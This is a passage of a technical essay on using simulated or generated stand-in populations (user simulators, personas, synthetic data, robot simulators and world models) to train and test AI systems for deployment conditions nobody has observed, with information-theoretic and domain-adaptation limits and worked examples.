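# Synthetic Stand-in Populations for Deployment Conditions That Have Not Been Observed

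## What a stand-in population is and why developers use one

Developers often have to train or test an AI system before they have data on the people or surroundings it will encounter. In place of the missing data, they use a stand-in population, which is data that has been simulated or generated. Information-retrieval researchers simulated users in the 1970s, and builders of dialogue systems began doing so a few decades later, as Bernard and Balog recount in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024). Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate more text, have made stand-in populations much easier to produce, because one model can simulate a customer, fill in a questionnaire or write thousands of training examples.

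Suppose a retailer has built a customer-service agent, a language model that chats with customers and can look up orders, change addresses and issue refunds. The retailer trained and tested it on past chats, all from speakers of Standard American English. Next month the agent opens to everyone, including many customers who write in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). It may serve these customers less well. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that a retail agent completed 50.6% of tasks with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers.

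The target population is everyone who will use the agent, together with everything they will ask of it. The AAVE speakers are an unobserved condition, meaning a part of the target population from which the developer has no data, or no labelled data. A label is the right answer attached to an example, which here would be a note of what the customer wanted and what the agent should have changed in the order database. If the retailer asks a language model to play AAVE-speaking customers, those invented customers are the retailer's stand-in population.

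Statisticians describe a population by its distribution, which is how often each kind of case occurs, such as how many chats concern returns, how many customers hint at what they want instead of asking, and how many give up after two messages. A system that learns from one distribution can perform poorly on another. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, give the example of image classifiers that sometimes beat people on a standard test but struggle when the backgrounds in the pictures change. A stand-in is a guess at the distribution the developer cannot see. The sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, is the difference between how a system performs on the stand-in and on the target population.

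### Three degrees of "unobserved"

The retailer might be missing a little or a lot, and researchers treat the cases separately.

Suppose staff have read and labelled twenty AAVE chats from a pilot. Ha and Chen prove, for linear models, that a small number of labels can help a lot when the new population differs from the old one in only a few respects. The developer also needs plenty of old data and unlabelled new data, but the number of new labels required then grows with the number of things that changed, not with the total number of input features.

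An estimate from twenty real chats has high variance, meaning that it depends heavily on which chats happen to be sampled. An estimate from simulated chats can also have bias, which is error in one direction that more data does not reduce. If the agent's true success rate with these customers is 40%, a random sample of twenty chats will typically miss it by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Ten thousand simulated chats reduce this random error to half a point. But if the simulated customers are easier to serve than the real ones, the estimate will be too high by the resulting difference in success rate, however many chats are simulated. In this example, the simulator is more accurate than the twenty real chats only if its bias is below about 11 points, and developers cannot measure that bias from the simulated chats alone.

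Next, suppose the retailer has only unlabelled examples. Its logs contain AAVE chats, but no one has recorded which of them ended properly. The retailer can compare their wording with that of its stand-in. Whether the chats help further depends on whether the hidden answer causes the input or the input causes the answer. If the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, a change in the inputs can reveal something about how the relation between the two has shifted. Ha and Chen note that the inputs alone reveal nothing about that relation when the input causes the answer. A customer's wish causes the message, so the retailer is arguably in the first situation, where unlabelled chats can help. It still has no straightforward way to find out whether its adaptation has failed, because that requires labels.

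A developer may also have no data at all from the deployment conditions. Methods for this case prepare the system for the worst shift the developer can think of, which tends to make it too cautious when the real shift is milder. Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company, simulates drives past a tornado, a lion and an elephant, situations its fleet has never recorded. Such a stand-in can include only what its maker already knew or had in other data.

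### Five kinds of stand-in

A physics simulator stands in for a robot's surroundings. Engineers specify the shapes, masses and friction of objects and the equations of motion. Given a robot's action, the simulator computes the resulting movements and sensor readings. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025) name MuJoCo and Gazebo as typical examples in *A Survey*.

A world model does a similar job without the equations. It learns from recorded video, takes in the current scene and an action, and predicts what the cameras would show next. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 200 papers, stresses that such a model reproduces visual patterns from its training data and does not solve physical laws. Only 6 of the 163 systems audited in the review let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the simulation runs, so a developer usually has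 to infer these from the images.

Persona populations stand in for people. They are large sets of descriptions built from census tables, surveys and profiles, and a language model can act as each person described while it answers questions or uses a product. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest so far, with 8.3 billion records of up to 1,290 attributes each. Some records were sampled from a graph that keeps related attributes consistent, such as English proficiency and native language, and others were extracted from biographies, product reviews and survey answers.

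A user simulator takes a goal, such as returning a lamp and getting a refund to a card, and the chat so far, and writes the customer's next message to the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that developers often also use the simulator to grade the agent afterwards.

Generating training examples involves no interaction. Developers supply some real examples, rules or a description and get back finished examples, usually with labels. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) cites artificial scans of rare brain tumours and a Microsoft collection of rendered faces with randomised features and lighting. In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote conversations in Standard American English and then rewrote them in eight other national varieties, including Irish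 and Philippine English, under rules that linguists and native speakers had checked. AAVE is not among them, though the retailer could copy the method.

### Why developers settle for a substitute

Cost is the most commonly cited reason for using a stand-in population. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, four shopping tasks were expected to take a participant 35 to 40 minutes, and every change to the agent would require a new round of paid participants. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a persona population from published studies of human subjects for under 50 cents per task. Li and colleagues also cite speed, since a human study can take weeks and simulated trials take hours. They add that a developer can run the same simulated customers again after each change, which real customers would not tolerate.

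Developers also use stand-ins to protect privacy, since real chats contain addresses and order histories, and a rendered face doesn't belong to a real person. This reason is weaker when the stand-in is built from real people's records, as part of the MatrAIx collection is. The collection's makers remove names and contact details, but an unusual combination of the remaining attributes can still identify someone.

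Danger is another reason to use a stand-in. Robots break things while they learn, and no one would send a truck the wrong way down a street to see how a driverless car reacts. The last of the usual reasons is rarity. Some conditions, such as tornadoes on the road, are rare in the world, and a developer who wants to prepare for them has little besides simulation. Others are rare only in the developer's data, as AAVE speakers are in the retailer's logs. More than 80% of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers do not use Standard American English, according to Oh and colleagues. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about forty people for most of the groups they compared. The retailer could do the same, so it uses a stand-in to save money and time rather than out of necessity.

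### Training on a stand-in and testing on one

The retailer could put its simulated customers to two uses, and an error in them does different damage in each.

A stand-in population used for training shapes the system itself. Developers can use it for fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, in this case invented AAVE chats with good replies. They can also use it for reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no replies to copy. The agent tries something, receives a numerical reward (1 if the right refund went through, 0 if not) and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps each situation to the next action, to collect more reward. A user simulator supplies the customer's side of these practice conversations, so it determines which situations the agent practises. If the simulated customers always open with their order number, the agent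 gets no practice in asking for it, and real customers who leave it out get worse service. Zhou and colleagues warn that training against unfaithful simulators can push agents in a direction that does not match what users need.

Testing an agent on a stand-in population doesn't change the agent, but it affects what people believe about it. If the simulated customers are too patient, the agent scores too high and the retailer launches it when it should have held it back. If they are too difficult, the retailer delays a good agent or spends a month fixing a fault that no real customer would have encountered.

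How much a test on a stand-in can establish depends on what its makers claim for it. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used grammatical rules to rewrite requests to an email assistant in four varieties of English without changing the task. On a question-answering task, the assistant got 92.8% right with the original wording, and each variety lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 3.9 points. The paper calls the rewrites "synthetic stress tests rather than samples of how individual speakers write", which is suitably modest. The result is good evidence that the assistant is sensitive to wording but poor evidence of how often a Nigerian customer would get a wrong answer, particularly because Oh and colleagues found that rules of this kind, applied directly, produce exaggerated and often antiquated dialect.

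Bernard and Balog put the difference between the two uses formally. For training, they want the simulated users' policy to be as similar as possible to that of real users. For testing, they want the agent's score to come out nearly the same with both:

|M(CA, U) − M(CA, U\*)| ≤ ε

Here M is the measure of performance, CA the conversational agent, U the real users, U\* the simulated ones, and ε the error the developer will tolerate. A simulator can rank two agents correctly and still be close to useless for deciding whether to launch, as when it reports success rates of 5% and 80% for agents that really succeed 10% and 20% of the time.

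A simulator that behaves more like real users does not necessarily predict an agent's scores better. Bernard and Balog tested this with five sets of dialogues and five simple simulators that differed in patience and attitude. They ranked the simulators by how closely they matched the reference users' behaviour and by how well they predicted scores, and the two rankings ran in opposite directions in six of ten comparisons. In one, the simulator that behaved more like the reference users was off by 80 points on the agent's success rate, while a less similar one was off by 20. The experiment was small, and four of the five sets had no record of success, so the researchers used a formula to fill it in.

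Training data may not need to be realistic. Offenhuber cites computer vision work in which implausible images made models more robust, and argues that the quality of synthetic data depends on how much it helps the trained model, regardless of what it represents. If so, someone has to test the trained model on real cases, and a retailer with no AAVE chats can't do that for AAVE.

An agent that has adapted to the quirks of its simulated customers will score well when tested on the same stand-in, because the test contains the same quirks. DialectLLM allows a rough measurement of this effect, since Oh and colleagues used their generated conversations both to fine-tune a model and to test how well it identified a conversation's dialect. They kept the seed words of the training and test conversations separate so the model could not simply remember them, but the same process generated both sets.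 On the generated test, accuracy rose from about 33% to 91%, averaged over conversation lengths and versions of the data. On real text from a corpus of English around the world, it rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model something about real dialects, but a developer with only the generated test would have greatly overestimated how much.

Not all of that difference comes from the stand-in. The real text covers only six of the nine dialects, and some of its labels are debatable. The model often labeled Irish conversations Scottish because of "wee", a word used in both countries. When Oh and colleagues offered only the six dialects present as answers, accuracy on the real text rose from 47.4% to 72.7%, a gain of 25 points compared with 58 on the generated test.

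## What simulated data can say about a population nobody has observed

The retailer has no usable AAVE chats, so whatever is accurate about its simulated AAVE speakers must come from its other records or from knowledge that someone else put into the generator. Running the generator adds no further information about AAVE speakers. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on data can increase the information the data contain about their source.

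Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to generated data. They write X for the facts a developer cares about, D for the data the developer holds, and Z for what a procedure makes out of D. Their Z is a trained model, but a batch of simulated customers fits just as well. Mutual information, written I(X; Z), is the amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about X. If the procedure has no contact with X except through D, then

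I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

The proof is short. What D and Z jointly reveal about X does not depend on which of them one looks at first, so

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The second term on the left is what Z adds for someone who already has D. It is zero because the procedure made Z from D alone. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D). A generator also uses random numbers to make its simulated customers differ from one another, but these have no connection to real customers, so they don't raise the limit. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares drawing more samples to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but not resolution.

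Generated data have nevertheless improved language models a great deal, especially in mathematics and programming. Li, Sun and Deng attribute this to an outside signal, S, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, that accepts some outputs and rejects others. The limit then becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

where the last term is what the signal reveals about X beyond D. The retailer has such a signal for half of its problem. Its order database shows whether a simulated refund went through, but nothing it owns shows whether an AAVE speaker would have written the message. It could ask a language model to judge that, though the judge's knowledge would come from much the same text as the simulator's. Repeating the process does not help either. Li, Sun and Deng trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts, round after round, and it became stricter until it rejected nearly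 everything, although the responses it was judging had not changed.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this kind of argument assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength using only the rules of the game, without human data. By standard definitions of information it learned almost nothing, since the rules already determine what good play is. But the simulated games were informative to a learner that could not work out all the consequences of the rules. The objection is fair, and it explains much of the value of physics simulators, since an engineer can know every equation and still not know whether the robot will fall over. The rules of chess, however, are complete and correct. The retailer's assumptions about AAVE speakers may be false, and a simulation can only work out what follows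 from them. Finzi and colleagues also say that their measure of learnable structure does not guarantee success on any specific new task.

### What each kind of stand-in draws on

Physics simulators are built on the best-tested knowledge. The laws of motion hold even in a warehouse that no robot has entered, but engineers still have to measure or guess the friction of its floor and the wear in the robot's gripper. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves guarantees for robots trained without real data, but these assume that the real environment is among the simulated ones. A world model learns only from recorded video, so its knowledge is weakest for scenes unlike any that were filmed.

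Persona populations draw on census tables for real data about where people live, how old they are and which languages they speak. Censuses don't record how people react when a shop refuses a refund, so the language model playing each persona fills that in from its training text. A persona population can therefore include the right number of elderly widowers but misrepresent how they react to the refusal.

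A user simulator gets nearly everything from the language model's training text, apart from the goal and instructions its developer writes. That text presumably contains plenty of AAVE in lyrics, fiction and social media posts, and much less in chats with shops. Generated training examples draw on a few real cases, hand-written rules and, again, a language model. The rules can include expert knowledge. For example, linguists and native speakers checked the rules for DialectLLM.

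The amount of knowledge behind simulated data is as hard to establish as its quality. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, point out that someone who receives generated data can't assume they are very informative without knowing how many relevant people were in the original data. The retailer doesn't know whether its simulator's AAVE is based on ten million messages or ten thousand. Dale and colleagues add that the problem gets worse if the generator's training data overlap with data the user already has, because the user may then count the same evidence twice.

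### A limit on the error in the new population

How far can success on a stand-in limit the errors on real people? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, answer this for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. The retailer might have one that reads a message and predicts whether the customer wants a refund. Let S be the source population, which supplied the labelled examples (here the stand-in), and T the target population. For every classifier h in the class under consideration,

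ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The two ε terms are error rates on the target and the source. The divergence d measures the difference between the two populations' inputs that classifiers in this class can detect. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

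The inequality follows from comparing h with that best joint classifier, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the three terms.

A developer with no target data can estimate only the first term. Half the divergence could be anything from 0 to 1, so any target error rate is consistent with the inequality. With unlabelled target messages, the developer can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell stand-in messages from real ones. Half the divergence is about 0 if the best such classifier does no better than chance, 0.2 if it is right 60% of the time, and 1 if it is always right. Estimating λ requires labelled target messages, because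 λ includes an error rate on the target. With those labels, the developer can also measure the original classifier's target error directly.

If the refund classifier is wrong on 5% of simulated messages, the detector is right 60% of the time, and λ is 2%, the error on real AAVE messages is at most 27%. Suppose a common phrase means "refund" in the simulated chats and "exchange" in the real ones. No classifier can label that phrase correctly in both. If this raises λ to 40%, the limit rises to 65%, even though the retailer's unlabelled logs look the same as before.

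The full theorem also includes a term for the error in estimating the divergence from a finite sample. For a class with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of only 10, and 10,000 messages from each population, this term is about 0.57 at 95% confidence. Adding it to the other terms gives a bound that rules out very little, so the inequality is more useful for identifying which quantities must be small than for calculating a numerical bound.

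Developers usually assume that labels relate to inputs in a similar way in the observed and unobserved populations. A common version of this assumption is covariate shift, under which the mix of inputs changes but any given input has the same chance of each label in both populations. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) lists it as the condition for using generated data to move from one domain to another. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that without target labels, no algorithm can guarantee success from covariate shift and a small divergence alone. In one of its examples, the inputs are evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The odd-numbered points belong to the source and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points belong to the target and all have label 1. The classifier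 picks a cut-off and answers 1 below it and 0 above. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both populations, and the divergence can be arbitrarily small. Yet the cut-off that is perfect on the source is wrong on essentially every target point.

This matters for anyone who improves a stand-in by making it look more like unlabelled real data. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result, with a counterexample in which the learned features match across the two populations and the source error is small, but the classifier fails on the target. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) describes settings in which unlabelled data still provably help, though the number of examples required can be very large even under strong assumptions.

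### Overlap and transportability

Two ideas from causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effects of actions, describe what a developer has to assume. The first is overlap, also called positivity: every kind of case that occurs in the target population must have some chance of occurring in the data. If dialect affects how well the agent does, the retailer's chats violate overlap, because they are all in Standard American English. A common remedy for mismatched data is to give more weight to the cases that occur more often in the target population. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that this remedy cannot be applied where the source data does not cover the target, because there are no cases to weight.

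Overlap is also harder to achieve when descriptions are more detailed. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows this for comparisons of treated and untreated people. Twenty yes-or-no traits give over a million combinations, so 10,000 chats can cover less than 1% of them. Removing traits restores overlap but may remove one that matters.

The other idea is transportability. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it as a licence to carry an effect found by experiment in one population over to another where nobody has run the experiment. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the result for New York is

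P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here z is an age group, do(x) means giving everyone treatment x, y is the outcome, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment cures 30% of younger patients and 10% of older ones. If 70% of Los Angeles patients are younger, it cures 24% of patients there. If 40% of New York patients are younger, it will cure 18% there.

The formula depends on a causal assumption that researchers can't confirm from the data. In a variation by Pearl and Bareinboim, nobody recorded age, so language proficiency takes its place. Proficiency is correlated with age but doesn't affect the outcome. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers differ in proficiency only because they learn languages earlier in life, but it may need reweighting if they differ because they are older. The same data fit both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask researchers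 to draw a selection diagram, a chart of causes and effects with a marker on each mechanism that might differ between the populations. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both. If every mechanism has a marker, nothing learned in one city can be applied to the other.

A persona population has the same structure as the transport formula. The census provides P\*(z), the share of each kind of person, and the language model provides the behaviour of each kind. Better census data improve the estimated shares but not the simulated behaviour.

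### Two worked examples

Suppose an agent serves groups A, B and C, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its customers. It fails 8% of the time with A and 12% with B, but nobody has a single chat from C. C's failure rate doesn't affect the chats from A or B, so the developer's data are equally probable whether the agent fails 10% or 40% of the time with C. A generator fitted to those data will produce the same simulated C customers in both cases. If the simulated customers indicate a 10% failure rate, the developer's estimate is right in the first case and 30 percentage points too low in the second. An estimate of 25% is off by 15 points in either case, and no estimate guarantees a smaller error. The failure rate across all customers is 9.6% in the first case and 15.6% in the second. With no assumption about C, it could be anything from 7.6% to 27.6%.

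The unobserved part can also be a range of values. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) simulates HIV trials that enrolled nobody whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, was above 300. A straight line fitted below 300 remains correct above it in one scenario but not in the other, and data from below 300 cannot be used to tell the two scenarios apart.

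*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) proves a general version of this argument for generated cases of a rare class. Two populations can yield almost the same result on any calculation from the sample and the generated cases, even though those cases are valid in one population and invalid in the other. A developer therefore cannot validate a stand-in using only the sample and the stand-in itself. The usual check finds the real example nearest to each generated case and tests whether it belongs to the rare class, but the generator often built the case from that same example. When Hassanat and colleagues held out some real cases and used them as the standard, the usual check understated the share of invalid cases in 96–99% of comparisons.

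In the second example, the developer has outside knowledge of C, but it is somewhat wrong. The agent fails 40% of the time with C but 50% of the time with the simulated customers. With 100 simulated people, the standard error, or the typical size of the random error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With 10,000, it is 0.5 points.

| Simulated people | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | How often the interval contains 40% |
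|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 40% to 60% | A little under half the time |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 49% to 51% | Practically never |

The larger simulation estimates the simulator's own failure rate very precisely, but the typical total error, random and systematic together, falls only from 11.2 points to 10.0.

Dale and colleagues prove a related result for a generator fitted to the developer's own sample. Adding the generated data does not change the Fisher information, which determines how small the standard error of an unbiased estimate can be. They compare counting generated data as new observations to misusing the bootstrap, which gauges uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the original data. An example of that misuse is drawing a million resamples and reporting a standard error as if one had interviewed a million people. As *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*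 explains, generated data can still reduce total error by smoothing out noise in a small sample, though this adds some bias. That does not help with C, because there is no sample from C to smooth.

### When outside knowledge is good enough

Developers usually know something about the missing group, and that knowledge can help a lot. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, show how much, using a trial of text messages that offered people either a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections or a walk-in test. They deleted the women from the data and then asked how offering the kits would affect testing at a clinic where 57% of patients are women. Among the men in the trial, 53% of those offered a kit got tested, against 21% of those offered a walk-in test. If those rates hold for the clinic's men and one assumes nothing about its women, offering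 kits instead of walk-in tests could change the clinic's overall testing rate by anything from a fall of about 44 percentage points to a rise of about 71.

Zivich and colleagues added a small model of how women's responses differ from men's. With accurate inputs, the estimate almost matched the one from the full trial, though with less precision. Those inputs came from the data on women that the researchers had deleted, so the result shows that correct knowledge helps, but not that anyone would have had it. The estimate exaggerated the benefit when the signs of the inputs were reversed, and also when the difference between men and women was ignored. A developer who declines to model the missing group and applies the old results to everyone is assuming that the difference is zero. For the retailer, that would mean assuming the agent serves AAVE speakers as well as anyone else, which is hard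 to reconcile with what Seshadri and colleagues measured.

Outside knowledge deserves more trust when the developer can trace it to evidence about the target, or to a law that has held in many different conditions. An engineer can trace a friction coefficient to a measurement. Zivich and colleagues suggest looking to trials in other places, observational studies and panels of experts. Knowledge deserves much less trust when its only source is a language model's output, even when the model is right.

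It also helps to assume a range of values instead of a single one. When Zivich and colleagues allowed women's responses to differ from men's by an uncertain amount in either direction, the estimate became less precise but still favoured the kits. The retailer could likewise vary how patient, terse or indirect its simulated customers are. If the agent does acceptably well with all of them, the launch decision depends less on which version is right, provided the real customers fall within the range.

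A developer with data from several groups can also test its simulator on a group it has observed. It can hold out group B's data, simulate B from A's data and the same outside knowledge, and compare the result with B's real chats. If the simulator fails this test, the developer has no good reason to trust it on C. Passing gives more reason to trust it, but applying the result to C still assumes transportability, which is doubtful if the language model was trained on far more text by people in B than by people in C. Checking the simulation of C directly requires real data from C. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) observes that a shortage of real data is often the reason for using generated data.

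## Simulators and world models for training and scoring robots

Robots are a favourable case for stand-in populations because engineers can write down most of what governs the deployment conditions. Suppose a company must train a robot arm to push boxes into place in a warehouse that the company can't enter until opening day. Its engineers know the laws of motion and lack only a fairly short list of measurements, such as how slippery the shelves are, how much the boxes weigh and how quickly the arm's motors respond to commands.

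The company can use a simulator to train the arm's policy or to score an existing one. The standard training method is about a decade old and has some theory behind it. Scoring has changed quickly since 2025, as developers have begun to test robots inside world models. Some now report correlations of 0.99, though those figures need careful interpretation.

### Domain randomization step by step

Engineers who don't know a setting could guess it, but then they may get a policy that works only if the guess is right. Domain randomization replaces the single guess with many simulators whose unknown settings vary at random. It starts from an ordinary simulator, which the engineers match to the physical robot as closely as they can. Chen and colleagues, who analysed the method in 2021, explain that this calibration helps the random variation to cover the real conditions. The remaining steps are:

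1. The engineers list the settings they are still unsure of and choose a range for each, say friction between 0.2 and 0.8 and box weights between 1 and 15 kilograms.
2. At the start of every practice episode, the computer draws a value for each setting, usually with equal probability across the range. The policy does not receive these values.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts one policy to collect as much reward as possible on average over all the draws.
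4. The engineers load this policy onto the real arm without training it on any real data.

In 2016 Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone's controller entirely on rendered scenes, varying the rendering settings heavily, and then flew a real drone with it. Tobin and co-authors (2017) used the technique to transfer deep neural networks from simulation to the real world. OpenAI (2018) applied it to a robot hand that manipulates objects with its fingers, training the hand entirely in simulation with random values for surface friction, joint damping and the object's appearance. These demonstrations showed that the method can work, but left open why it works and when it should fail.

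### What the theory guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can do nearly as well in the real world as the best possible policy, provided that one of the simulators matches the real world. The engineers don't need to know which one. The theorems don't apply if none of them matches, for example if the warehouse shelves slope and every simulator has level shelves.

The quantity they bound is

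Gap(π) = V(π\*) − V(π)

where V is the expected total reward in the real world, π is the trained policy and π\* is the best policy for that world. They call this the sim-to-real gap, although it compares two policies in one world, and the term more often compares one policy in two worlds. An arm could succeed 60% of the time both in simulation and in the warehouse and still have a large gap in this sense, because another policy might have reached 95%.

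Suppose a task lasts H steps and each step earns at most one point, so that no policy can lose more than H points. With M simulators, the loss is at most a constant times

D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits how many steps the robot needs, on average, to get from any situation to any other. Leaving the logarithm aside, a task that is a hundred times as long has only ten times the loss, so the loss per step shrinks to a tenth. The bound is better still if every pair of simulators differs clearly in the outcome of at least one action. The loss then grows only with powers of the logarithm of H.

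None of this works unless the policy has memory. Suppose there are two simulators, one with a rough shelf, where only a hard push succeeds, and one with a slick shelf, where only a gentle push does. The arm makes 100 pushes in each. A policy that reacts only to the current camera image gets the same input before every push, so it averages 50 successes across the two shelves whatever it does. A policy with memory can push hard once and use the result to choose correctly from then on, so it succeeds at least 99 times on either shelf. Developers therefore often use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. Training across varied simulators teaches such a network to identify which conditions it is in.

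The proof also shows that the guarantee is weak for an unusual target. Nobody knows exactly what the trained policy does, so Chen and colleagues construct and analyse a simpler one. When the simulators differ clearly, this policy tries informative actions, rules out the simulators that don't fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that is left. Suppose it loses at most C points in each of the M simulators. Its average loss is then at most C, and so is the trained policy's, because training found the policy with the lowest average loss. No loss can be negative, so the trained policy's loss in any single simulator is at most M × C. With 100 simulators and an average loss of 2 points, the trained policy could lose nothing in 99 of them and 200 points in the one that matches the warehouse.

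In practice, the robot also has to be able to recover from any situation. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which it can't, and the loss grows in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. For example, an arm that learns how fragile a box is by crushing it can't use what it learned on that box.

The other condition concerns settings like friction, which can take any value in a range. The chance of drawing the exact real value is then zero, so the theory assumes that nearby simulators behave similarly, and the main part of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing one of them. Widening the ranges lowers that probability and makes the bound larger. If ten settings must each land within a particular tenth of their range, the probability is one in ten billion.

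The bound is nearly useless as a numerical forecast. With 100 simulators and a D of 10, and ignoring the constant and the logarithm, it falls below H, the loss of a policy that earns nothing, only for tasks longer than 100 million steps, or about 116 days of non-stop work at ten actions a second. The theory is more useful as a list of what has to be true for randomization to work.

### Fitting the range to recorded data

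In the early work, developers chose broad ranges that looked reasonable. The bound for clearly different simulators grows with the cube of their number. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) attributes this partly to the method ignoring any data that developers already have from the real system. The paper tightens the logarithmic part of the bound, but the bound still grows with the cube of the number of simulators.

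They study an alternative that fits the range to recordings before training begins. The recordings consist of triples: a state s, the action a that the robot took, and the next state s′. The developer looks for the mean and spread of the settings that make the whole record most probable:

maximise over φ: Σ log E[ P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ], with ξ drawn from p_φ

Here ξ is one full set of settings, P_ξ is the simulator with those settings, and φ is the mean and spread of the distribution p_φ. Training then continues as before, but with settings drawn from the fitted distribution instead of the broad one.

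Fickinger and colleagues prove that, if the recorded actions are informative, the fitted mean approaches the true settings and the spread shrinks to zero as recordings accumulate. When an arm pushes boxes slowly, the resistance it meets depends mainly on weight multiplied by friction, so a heavy box on a slick shelf and a light box on a rough one resist much the same. If the log contains only slow pushes, the fit converges on a set of weight and friction combinations that explain the log equally well. If the real world lies outside the family of simulators, the fit converges on the best-fitting simulator in the family, which is still wrong however much data there is.

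The main theorems show that the fitted settings converge, but not how much better the resulting policy will do on a real robot. For that, Fickinger and colleagues point to experiments such as those on DROPO, a fitting method by Tiboni and co-authors (2023) that transferred better than uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

This approach helps the company with only some of its unknowns. Logs from an old warehouse contain information about the arm's motor delay and gripper wear, which will carry over to the new one, but not about the new shelves. It would be sensible to fit the arm's settings closely to the logs and keep wide ranges for the shelves and boxes.

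### Simulated practice against real practice

Randomizing numerical parameters cannot produce a new room or an unfamiliar kind of box. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 360-degree photograph of a real room, uses a generative model to rebuild the room in three dimensions, and loads the result into a physics simulator with objects that resemble the real ones. It then edits the replica's layout, materials, lighting and objects to make variants called digital cousins. Scripted skills perform the task in each variant, and a policy learns to imitate the resulting demonstrations.

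They tested the trained policies on real robots, in scenes and with objects that had not appeared in training:

| Training demonstrations | Success in new scenes | Success with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 33% | 27% |
| 50 from the replica | 33% | 25% |
| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 100 in total, with random lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
| 50 real and 50 from the variants | 55% | 48% |

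A second batch of 50 real demonstrations added 4 points in new scenes, while 50 simulated demonstrations from the variants added 22, so variety apparently helped more than realism there. Ordinary domain randomization of lighting and textures captured about two-thirds of the 22-point gain. Its shortfall against the variants is less certain, because each configuration had 20 real trials and a success rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 11 points before averaging over tasks. The comparison was also a little unfair to domain randomization, which varied only appearance and none of the physical settings that the theory is about.

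World models can also be used to produce training demonstrations. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) had a person steer a robot arm that existed only in generated video, and recorded the sessions. They trained policies on 100 of these demonstrations or on 100 real ones, for five tasks including sweeping up a pile and threading a rope through clips. One task took place in the physics simulator MuJoCo and the rest on a real robot. Diffusion Policy scored 87.9% with world-model demonstrations and 90.3% with real ones, ACT scored 76.2% and 73.6%, and the larger model π0.5 scored 73.1% and 88.8%. Wang and colleagues describe performance as comparable throughout, but that description does not fit π0.5 well, since it scored nearly 16 points lower with world-model demonstrations.

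The equal count of 100 also excludes the real data used to build the world model. For each real task, the team recorded about 600 episodes of the robot playing with the objects, which took one person around six hours. Play takes less effort to collect than expert demonstrations, and the same model can produce any number of further demonstrations. But the simulated demonstrations depended on these recordings, so they could not replace real data in a place where the developer has none.

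### Correlation, ranking and error

A developer who wants to score policies in simulation needs to know how far to believe the scores. Most papers answer with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. For policies with simulated scores x and real scores y, and averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

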